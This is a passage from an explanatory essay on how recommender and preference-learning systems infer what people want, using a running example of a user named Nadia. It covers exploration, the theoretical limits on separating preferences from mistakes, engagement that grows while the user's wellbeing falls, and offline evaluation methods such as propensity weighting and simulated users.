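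The study provides weaker evidence that exploration helped the model learn to select better. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was below the outcome model's at first and about equal by the end, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference. The researchers could update each model only with applicants whom both it and the recruiters had selected, which limited what it could learn. They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to be hired during 2018. The exploring model detected the change much sooner, because the outcome model selected so few Black applicants that it rarely received data on their outcomes. When the researchers instead made minority applicants less likely to be hired, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of them it selected.

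Hiring yield also measures only whether managers made an offer and the applicant accepted, so it includes any bias in the managers' decisions and leaves out how well people did the job. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, only 296 had performance ratings. In the small group with data, people whom the imitation model favoured tended to have slightly worse ratings and fewer promotions, while the other models' scores had positive or negligible correlations with both. These results give no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower hiring yield to get better employees, but the sample is too small and selective to rule it out.

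### Who pays for a bad suggestion

Exploration makes some recommendations worse, and the person who receives them may not be the one who benefits. If Nadia tries a dish she dislikes, she has one bad lunch but gets better recommendations afterwards. If the app pools data across customers, the first people to see a new dish test it for everyone else. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that entirely random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16%. iFood limited this kind of loss by showing its random collections only rarely.

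Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, propose pairing a risky niche item with a safe popular one. In their model, a platform shows two items at a time. Everyone likes popular items moderately, while a small minority loves niche items and everyone else mildly dislikes them. If that minority is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never learns which users are in the minority. Under their proposal, the platform starts with one item of each kind, then keeps showing niche items to users who choose them and switches to two popular items for users who don't.

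The table compares this policy with always showing popular items. The first column is the weight the platform gives each round relative to the previous one, so a higher number means later rounds count for more.

| Weight on the next round | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

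The safe item limits the loss, because a user who dislikes the niche item can pick the other one. But the size of the benefit depends on the model's generous assumption that the rarer niche fans are, the more they love niche items. If they make up 1% of users, each values a niche item at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item. All of the gain in average utility goes to them. For everyone else, the formulas imply that the trial makes the first round about 24% less valuable and usually ends after that round. Besbes and colleagues also tested less extreme distributions of taste, without giving the platform that information. A similar policy still produced large gains in utility with little loss of engagement when niche fans were rare and the platform was patient.

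Nadia's app could use the same approach by listing the burger first and the soup second. If she can tell at a glance that she doesn't want soup, the experiment only takes up a little space on her screen. She is less protected from a bad suggestion if she can't judge the soup until she has eaten it. She has no protection if an agent orders a single dish for her without asking before it tries something new.

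## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Nadia's app also delivers snacks. At four o'clock each workday, it shows her a bag of chips at the top of the screen and an apple below, and she orders the chips 73% of the time. She may like chips more than apples. She may have planned to eat the apple and then given in to temptation. Or she may be busy and tap whatever is at the top.

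The logit choice model fits all three explanations equally well. To produce 73%, the overall pull of the chips has to exceed that of the apple by 1, because exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.73. It makes no difference to the prediction where that 1 comes from:

| Explanation | How much better chips are for her | Extra pull towards chips | Total | Chance of chips | What the app should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
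| She likes chips more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | Keep the chips at the top |
| Chips tempt her against her own plans | −0.5 | 1.5 (temptation) | 1 | 73% | List the apple first, or hide the chips |
| She taps whatever is at the top | 0 | 1 (position) | 1 | 73% | Decide on other grounds, such as price |

The app can check for a position effect by swapping the two snacks. If Nadia taps whatever is at the top, her chip orders will fall from 73% to 27%. Under the other explanations, they will stay at 73%. But swapping the snacks can't separate liking from temptation, and neither can observing more afternoons with the same two snacks.

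Many systems never vary the context. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues give the example of retirement plans in *Human bias in algorithm design*. Suppose people save more when contributions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of current pay. An algorithm trained only on contributions from pay rises would infer that people want to save a lot, while one trained only on contributions from current pay would infer that they want to save little.

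### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They split a person into a goal and a way of deciding. The goal is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The way of deciding is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. The behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A split is compatible with the behaviour if

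p(R) = π

The observer in this set-up already knows π in full and can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing. But every possible reward function R is still compatible with π, because R can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever R is.

Suppose, to match their set-up, that Nadia orders the chips every time. Here are four ways to split her behaviour:

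| Split | Score for chips | Score for the apple | How she decides | What an app serving her goal would order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempted | −0.5 | 0 | Gives in to whatever tempts her | The apple |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits, whatever her goal | Either |
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score | The chips |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score | The apple |

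Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three splits degenerate. Each can be extended to cover anyone's entire behaviour, but doing so reveals nothing about the person. The rational split gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The anti-rational split gives −1 to whatever the person does, so every choice is the worst available.

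Any plausible split between goal and planner has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. If every score in the goal is reversed, and the planner reverses the scores again before it acts, the two reversals cancel out. The choices stay the same, but the new goal implies that the person wants the opposite of what the original goal implied.

Opposite goals can plausibly explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent, and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. Seeing the steps of her reasoning would show which goal she has, but the call alone doesn't.

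An app with no information about which goal is right can't avoid the risk of a large loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which shows that whatever the app does, there is some goal under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A program for any compatible split into a planner and a goal can easily be turned into a program for the person's behaviour by running the planner on the goal, so no split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

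The degenerate splits come very close to this limit because each adds only a few short instructions, such as "score 1 for whatever she does", to the program for the behaviour. Simplicity can't rule out the mirror image of the correct split either, since reversing the scores twice also takes only a few instructions.

This reasoning assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct split has a one-character name, but they would already have to know it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

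Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the split most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, so a reasonable split contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

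People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A developer can use these assumptions to rule out absurd splits between preference and mistake, such as one in which Nadia hates everything she orders. The result is a bigger problem for cases like the chips, where liking and temptation are both plausible and the shared assumptions don't settle which is right.

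### Improving on a person requires a theory of their mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose a computer has unlimited processing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

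A perfectly accurate model of a person does exactly what the person would do, including the mistakes. To recommend better options than the person would choose, the system also needs an error model, which specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Developers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but this doesn't help them choose an error model, because predicting a choice correctly doesn't show whether the choice was good.

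Goldberg's models of clinicians also relied on a very simple error model, which treats every departure from the person's usual pattern as random error. But if chips tempt Nadia against her own plans, the 27% of days when she orders an apple are the days when she keeps to them. An app that treated the apple orders as mistakes would bring her chips every afternoon.

Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company.

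A wrong model of a person's errors can also become more convincing as data accumulate. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give several examples. In one, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, which she cares about but puts off until the last day. A standard model assumes that she acts in her own interest, with some random noise. Since a rational person would do the work immediately or not at all, after six days of waiting the model is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work on the ninth day, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

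Missing information can also make a mistake look like a preference. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model built on the assumption that she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk.

Judging a model by how accurately it predicts behaviour may even favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that correctly identifies her goal could score 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring it below 99%. They acknowledge that more detailed data might reveal the goal, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone who just likes reading textbooks. But an online service may have data about the studying and none about the exam.

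### The smart pantry and the inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. argue that this difficulty, which they call the inversion problem, affects most algorithms trained on human behaviour. The developer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data record only behaviour. Working backwards from the behaviour to the mental state requires a theory of how the mental state produces the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

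The main illustration is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos and, as a compromise, keeps a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders large bags, then more large bags. The owner eats them all, which makes the pantry's predictions look excellent. The manufacturer makes money only if customers are happy with the pantry in the long run, so the problem doesn't come from a conflict of interest.

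A study of Facebook suggests that something similar happens in practice. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from evidence that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm trained on quick, automatic behaviour should be more biased than one trained on deliberate behaviour. Facebook has an algorithm of each kind. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through fairly automatically, and People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully.

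Agan and colleagues audited Facebook's News Feed and People You May Know. News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users in India posts by their Hindu friends. (Kleinberg et al. describe the Indian result in the other direction, with Hindu users seeing fewer posts by Muslim friends.) The audit detected no such bias in People You May Know. According to Kleinberg et al., the pattern in News Feed remained after accounting for users' interest in the content, and when asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

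The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people respond to them, so the audit alone can't show that automatic behaviour is the cause. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they care less about posts from friends of another race. A laboratory experiment by the same team provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned some people to choose in a hurry. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reports that people favoured their own group especially strongly when they had to rush. The team then trained a recommender on these choices to rank film reviews. It was more biased when trained on rushed choices than on unhurried ones, and its bias was easier to detect than that of the people it learned from.

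### How engagement can rise while utility falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how a well-meaning platform can make things steadily worse for its users. In the model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's view determines what is good for the user.

Suppose Nadia's app adds a feed of short cooking videos. While she is still interested, each video is worth v to her reflective side. Watching it takes time she could have spent on something worth W. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the video triggers her impulsive side and she watches the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

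On average, her reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) videos and gains v − W from each. After that she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to hook her. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) videos, each of which costs her W in lost time. The averages for a visit are therefore

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective side also decides whether to open the feed at all, and does so only if the expected utility isn't negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the videos more moreish has the following effect:

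| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Utility per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that measures only how much she watches would see steady improvement until she quits. If it keeps the setting with the longest visits, it chooses p = 0.8, where she gets no benefit from the feed.

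The number of videos could also have risen because they hold her interest for longer. In that case, with q = 0.8 and p still at 0, she again watches five per visit on average, but her utility is 10 instead of 1.

Videos that hook people may also be more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Nadia's utility then rises slightly until p is about 0.29, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.85. The platform would still see visits get longer as p rises.

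Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Maximising engagement works well if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

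This is a theoretical model, and its result that people eventually quit depends on their knowing how much the feed harms them. If Nadia underestimated how often the videos hook her, she could keep coming back even though the feed leaves her worse off. The model also assumes that her reflective side is right about what is good for her, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

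### Assuming a particular bias

One response is to build a specific bias into the model and estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. Evans and colleagues do this for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward is divided by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

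In one example, people walk to lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Someone who doesn't foresee their own impatience takes the shortest route to the café and goes into a donut shop on the way, while someone who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the donuts. A program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise are, given the routes taken.

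In one test, a walker ate donuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that the walker preferred donuts. The model that allowed for it put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people shown the same routes, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

The assumption lets a model infer that someone prefers an option they choose less often, which a pure imitation model could never do. However, 59% is weak support, and the comparison with human judges shows only that the model and the judges make similar assumptions, not that those assumptions are right. Someone who wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed could also take the long route to the café. When people weren't told what the walker knew, they explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often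 than by temptation.

If the assumed bias is wrong, the model can misinterpret choices that would otherwise have been good evidence. Suppose Nadia simply likes chips, but the developer has assumed a temptation of 1.5. The app will estimate that chips are 0.5 worse for her than the apple and stop showing them. If she searches for them and orders them anyway, the app will treat that order as temptation too.

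### Modelling position and mental shortcuts

Position effects are easier to deal with, because a developer can vary the order of the options. Kleinberg et al. cite web search as a success. People tend to click results near the top even when better ones are lower down, and researchers used eye-tracking to measure this tendency and improve the rankings. Kleinberg et al. point out that the correction was valuable even though it left most of the searcher's mental state unknown.

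The correction assumes that a snack's position in Nadia's app is unrelated to how much she likes it. This is true if the app sometimes arranges the snacks at random, as iFood did with its collections, but not if it put the chips at the top because she kept ordering them. If the app then assumed a position effect of 1 when there was none, it would subtract 1 from a real preference of 1 and conclude that she doesn't care which snack she gets.

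Another approach is to model the shortcuts people use when comparing options. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, analysed the choices between kidney patients that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. Their model first learns how a person simplifies each feature, then combines the simplified features into a decision. A person might care whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. An ordinary logistic regression would miss this because it gives every extra dependent the same weight.

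The new model recovered such shortcuts from simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. One simulated person gave a point to patients who had waited more than six years, and the model learned a jump at about six years. On the simulated data, the model was 89% accurate, compared with 85% for logistic regression. On real people, the two were almost equally accurate. Both scored 90% in one study, and they scored 90% and 89% in the other.

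Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either account of how real people decide, although the two describe people very differently. In the new model of one participant's choices, extra years of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents. A system acting for this participant should follow that rule if it is their moral view. But if it is a way of getting through 60 comparisons quickly, copying it could deny a kidney to the patient they would have chosen with more thought. The model describes the rule but does not show whether it is a value or a mistake. Cousins and colleagues ask whether ruling out some known inconsistencies makes a model faithful to people's actual decisions or to an idealised version of them.

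### Collecting different kinds of behaviour

Developers can also compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is fairly automatic, while reading it to the end or writing a comment takes more thought. Kleinberg et al. suggest looking for content where these behaviours diverge, since clicks are probably least trustworthy there. Relying on the more deliberate behaviour reduces the bias, but some may remain. Estimating what people would do with even more thought means extending the trend beyond the data, which carries the same risk as predicting Nadia's taste for a curry with ten chillies.

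A small survey can help calibrate a large behavioural record. A pantry company might learn from a few hundred customers that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes mostly don't, then apply this to everyone. This approach assumes people can report what they want, but Morewedge and colleagues note that people often can't explain their own preferences. It also assumes that Nadia is like other people her age.

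Return visits are more informative than the length of a visit if people decide whether to come back when they are thinking clearly. In the video example, Nadia's time is worth 1, but other people's time may be worth more. The feed attracts everyone whose time is worth less than 3 when p = 0, less than 2 when p = 0.5, and less than 1.2 when p = 0.75. As p rises from 0 to 0.75, the average visit grows from two videos to five, but the number of visitors falls. A platform that tracked both would have a warning well before Nadia quit.

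Return visits are a misleading measure of preference if opening the app is a habit. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. Some of their earlier visits were therefore probably habitual, so a model that treated every visit as a considered decision would have overestimated how much they valued the site.

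A platform could also interrupt people with suggested breaks. If many users leave immediately after one, they were probably staying out of impulse, though some may leave because the interruption annoyed them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that when more users choose to add breaks to their own feeds, it is a sign that the platform is increasing engagement at the expense of utility.

People who add breaks are choosing what they will face later, rather than choosing an item on the spot. Such choices between menus can separate liking from temptation even when the choices from each menu are identical. Suppose that each morning the app lets Nadia decide whether the afternoon screen will show chips and an apple, or only an apple. She knows that she will order the chips 73% of the time if she sees them. Setting the value of an apple to 0, the menu with both snacks is worth the following to her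 in the morning:

| Explanation | Value of chips | Value of seeing both snacks | Menu she should choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She likes chips more | 1 | 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 | Both snacks |
| Chips tempt her against her own plans | −0.5 | 0.73 × −0.5 = −0.37 | Only the apple |
| She taps whatever is at the top | 0 | 0 | Either |

Someone who simply likes chips has no reason to give up the option of ordering them. If Nadia picks the apple-only menu in the morning and orders chips whenever they appear in the afternoon, temptation explains her choices much better than liking does. The walker who took a long route to avoid the donut shop and the pantry owner who bought only small bags made the same kind of choice.

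Choosing the menu with both snacks is weaker evidence. Someone who doesn't foresee temptation, like the walker who set off past the donut shop, will also choose it, so the choice doesn't show that Nadia will be glad she ate the chips. She could also choose the apple-only menu for reasons unrelated to temptation, such as wanting one fewer decision at four o'clock.

Even a clear choice of menu shows only that Nadia wants different things in the morning and the afternoon. Morewedge and colleagues observe that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones, many of which they enjoy. Treating the watch list as the real preference assumes that people judge better in advance than in the moment. If that is wrong, the app will keep offering Nadia films she thinks she ought to watch and apples she doesn't want to eat.

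## Testing recommendations the person has never tried

Suppose the developer of Nadia's app has chosen a standard for judging dishes, such as how she rates her lunch an hour after eating it. The developer needs to know whether a new model would recommend good dishes, including ones she has never eaten.

The usual test is to hide some of her past orders from the model and check how well it predicts them. Researchers call this offline evaluation because it uses stored data rather than live customers. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes it as the dominant method in recommender research, partly because most academics can't run live experiments. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of recommenders that match the mix of a person's past interests, found that 88% of studies used offline tests, 8% used studies with people, and only one paper included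 a live experiment.

### A perfect score and the wrong dish

Suppose Nadia would rate the app's nine familiar dishes from 3 to 7 out of 10, half a point apart, and the new lentil soup a 9. A model ranks the nine familiar dishes correctly but puts the soup last.

The model correctly orders all 36 pairs of the nine dishes, so it scores 100% on the record. Adding the soup makes 45 pairs. The model gets the nine new pairs wrong because it ranks the soup last, when the soup is better than every other dish. It still scores 80%, but it recommends the dish worth 7 instead of the soup.

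Regret measures this loss directly. It is the value of the best available option minus the value of the recommended one, so here it is 9 − 7 = 2 points. Compare a second model, which puts the soup first and ranks the other nine dishes in reverse:

| Model | Accuracy on 36 familiar pairs | Accuracy on all 45 pairs | Value of the recommended dish | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar dishes in order, soup last | 100% | 80% | 7 | 2 |
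| Soup first, familiar dishes reversed | 0% | 20% | 9 | 0 |

Accuracy weights every pair equally, while regret depends only on the dish the model ranks first. The second model therefore makes the better recommendation on this menu, though it would do very badly if the soup were unavailable.

Offline tests can also penalise good recommendations. If the developer hides 40 of Nadia's orders and none is for soup, a model that always recommends soup scores zero, even if she would have preferred soup each time.

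Many systems use one program to draw up a short list and a model to reorder it, so an untried option may never reach the model. When Polignano and colleagues took 30 candidates from a standard recommender, the list included the customer's next choice for only 12% to 23% of customers, depending on the catalogue. For the rest, even a perfect reordering could not have recommended that choice.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the combination of low prediction error and high regret an "error-regret mismatch". This mismatch can easily occur when an option is rare in the data. To rank the soup below the best familiar dish, a model has to underrate it by a little over 2 points. If soup makes up 1% of the data, that mistake adds about 0.02 points to the average error. If soup makes up 0.1%, it adds 0.002, and if soup never appears, it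 adds nothing.

They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, provided every option has some chance of appearing in the data. But the rarer the rarest option is, the lower the error has to be. In some cases, no record is good enough to rule out a bad recommendation. Suppose the developer accepts an average error of 1% of the rating scale, and the app lists 100 bad dishes. In any record, at least one of those dishes must account for 1% or less of the data. A model could overrate that dish by the full width of the scale, recommend it, and still pass the test.

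These are worst-case results. In *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a summary of the paper, Fluri notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case and that it is unclear how many real failures have this cause.

### Weighting the recommendations that were made

Counterfactual evaluation estimates what would have happened if an app had made different recommendations. To do this for a particular dish, it needs a log in which the app sometimes recommended that dish, ideally at random and with a known probability.

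Suppose the app handled 1,000 lunch orders and recommended the soup at random in 5% of them. For simplicity, assume Nadia always ate what the app recommended and later reported whether it pleased her. The soup pleased her 35 of the 50 times the app recommended it. The developer wants to know how often she would have been pleased if the app had recommended the soup every time.

Inverse propensity weighting, which the hiring researchers also used, answers this by dividing each result by the probability of observing it, known as the propensity:

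V = (1/N) × sum of (r_i / p_i)

The sum covers only the orders in which the app recommended the soup. N is the total number of orders, r_i is 1 if the soup pleased her and 0 if it didn't, and p_i is the probability that the app would recommend the soup on that occasion. Each showing had a 5% chance, so it counts 20 times:

V = (1/1,000) × (35 / 0.05) = 0.7

The plain average of the 50 showings is also 0.7, because the probability of showing soup never changed. The weights matter when that probability varies. Suppose half of the 1,000 days are cold, and the app recommends soup on 10% of cold days and 2% of hot ones. Nadia likes it in 45 of the 50 showings on cold days and 5 of the 10 on hot days. The plain average is 50/60, or 83%, which is too high because most of the showings were on cold days. Weighting each showing by the inverse of its probability gives (45/0.1 + 5/0.02) / 1,000 = 0.7,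 the correct figure for equal numbers of cold and hot days.

The method becomes erratic when the app rarely recommends the dish:

| Chance of recommending soup | Showings in 1,000 orders | Times it pleased her | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | – | undefined |

If the app recommends soup 0.1% of the time, each recommendation counts 1,000 times, so a single good lunch moves the estimate from 0 to 100%. Two good lunches move it to 200%, which is impossible for a rate. The estimates are still right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single run can be far off. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points when the app recommends soup 5% of the time and 84 points when it does so 0.1% of the time. If the app never recommends soup, the formula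 can't give an estimate because it divides by the propensity, which is zero.

A common improvement is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose the app happened to recommend soup 60 times rather than the expected 50, and it pleased Nadia 42 times. The original formula gives 0.84, which is inflated only because the app recommended soup more often than expected. The self-normalised version gives 42/60, or 0.7. It is slightly biased but often varies less.

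### Why logged ratings are not a random sample

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied propensity weighting, a method long used in surveys and medical studies, to recommender systems. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, and recommenders mostly show items they predict people will like, so stored ratings contain too few bad experiences.

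The team showed how badly this can mislead a developer. They used a model to fill in every rating for 944 users and 1,683 films, treated these as the "true" ratings, and revealed about 5% of them. A 4-star or 5-star rating was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a 1-star rating. They then compared two flawed predictors. One mistook so many 1-star films for 5-star films that half of its predicted favourites were films the user would hate. The other made the same number of mistakes but only confused 4-star films with 5-star ones.

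| Predictor | True average error | Error on revealed ratings | Error after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes 1 star for 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes 4 stars for 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

In the usual test, the worse predictor scored much better, because the films it got wrong were almost never in the data. Weighting the data gave the correct error for each predictor.

Schnabel and colleagues also used weighting to train recommenders, and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. In a test with 5,400 Yahoo users who each rated ten random songs, weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 stars. In a smaller study, 290 people shopped for a coat online and then rated 16 random coats, and the error fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

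When people choose what to rate, researchers have to estimate the propensities. The estimates can be wrong if people avoid an item for reasons missing from the data, much as judges in the bail study may have jailed defendants for reasons the researchers couldn't see.

### Adding a prediction to the estimate

The direct method trains an outcome model on the log, uses it to predict how much Nadia would like the soup on each of the 1,000 occasions, and averages the predictions. Its estimates are stable even for a dish the app has never recommended, but they are only as accurate as the outcome model, which may be what the developer is trying to test.

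A doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's prediction and uses the weighted showings to correct it. Suppose the outcome model gives the soup a 50% chance of pleasing Nadia every time. Over 50 showings it expects 25 good lunches, but there were 35. The estimate is therefore

0.5 + (35 − 25) / (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.7

The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, and it is usually steadier than weighting alone. In the case with 60 showings and 42 good lunches, it gives 0.74 instead of 0.84. *StableDR* (2022) describes a further extension for training recommenders that combines several propensity and prediction models and requires only one of them to be accurate.

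None of this helps if the app has never recommended soup. The developer then has no results from past recommendations to correct the prediction, and has to rely on the direct method and its assumptions.

### When offline and live results disagree

Companies generally make the final choice between two versions of a system with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each customer to one version and compares the results. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) still calls this the gold standard, and uses propensity weighting to make it more precise when the two versions often recommend the same things.

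Offline results usually determine which versions of a recommender are tested on live users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this process as a funnel, since live experiments can take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects. A recommender good at finding unfamiliar dishes could therefore fail the offline stage and never reach a customer.

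In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured how often the offline stage identifies the right system. They ranked 97 versions of film recommenders by how well they predicted held-out ratings from the website MovieLens. They then ranked the same versions using judgements from 51 MovieLens users, who had assessed how much they wanted to watch films from a much broader pool.

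Kendall's τ measures how closely the offline rankings of recommenders matched the ranking based on people's judgements. It is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For lists of ten films that people were very interested in watching, the highest τ from any offline design was 0.29, which means the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of recommenders, when guessing would give 50%. For lists of 100 films, the highest τ was 0.43. The recommender that did best on people's judgements came 40th in one of the most reliable offline tests overall.

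The results were worse for KuaiRec, a dataset with nearly complete viewing records for 1,411 people and 3,327 short videos. Every offline design gave a negative τ, between −0.17 and −0.59, so a developer would have done better by reversing the ranking. This may be partly because the team treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating and couldn't split the data by time. Neither dataset measures how people felt afterwards, but both show that how well a model predicts a sparse record can be a poor guide even to people's immediate reactions.

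A better offline score can also go with an improvement in one live result and a decline in another. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran an experiment at the German online shop OTTO with about 26.5 million product impressions. They varied the balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders in one model, and gave five groups of customers different settings. Their offline measure was the share of held-out clicks for which the clicked product appeared in the model's top 20. A 1% improvement in this measure went with a 0.9% increase in the click rate but a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Total sales still rose, so a shop might accept the lower purchase rate, but customers gain nothing from clicking on more products they don't want.

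*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that a live A/B test can choose the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison, even though the A/B test measures each algorithm more accurately. An A/B test gives each algorithm different customers, so one may get an easier group by chance, whereas much of this chance variation cancels out when an offline comparison evaluates both algorithms on the same data.

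If an A/B test measures each algorithm with a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(9 + 9), or 4.2 points. An offline method might have a standard error of 6 points for each algorithm but a correlation of 0.9 between the errors. The standard error of the difference is then √(36 + 36 − 2 × 0.9 × 36), or 2.7 points. Konishi and colleagues use this effect of correlated errors to improve A/B tests rather than replace them. The offline comparison still depends on the log containing relevant recommendations, which is the problem with the soup.

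### Simulated users

Simulated users seem to make up for missing data, because a program can rate any item. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* describes a language model that receives a person's past items and feedback, then chooses between two lists of recommendations. The method assumes that people will prefer lists that resemble what they liked before.

Testing an unfamiliar dish on a simulated user is circular. If a simulated Nadia is based on 200 orders without soup, its response to soup comes from the same record as the recommendation, plus general assumptions about people built into the language model. If the recommender and the simulated user share a mistaken assumption, their results will agree and the test won't reveal the mistake. The researchers intend the method to strengthen the offline stage, not to replace the final live test.

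A developer can at least check whether simulated users behave like real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) did this in *From Monolith to Mosaic* for 2,461 MovieLens users over two years. They combined five recommenders with 14 rules for how people choose from a list, such as always taking the top two films or favouring popular ones. Each month, the simulated users picked films and the team retrained the recommender on those choices.

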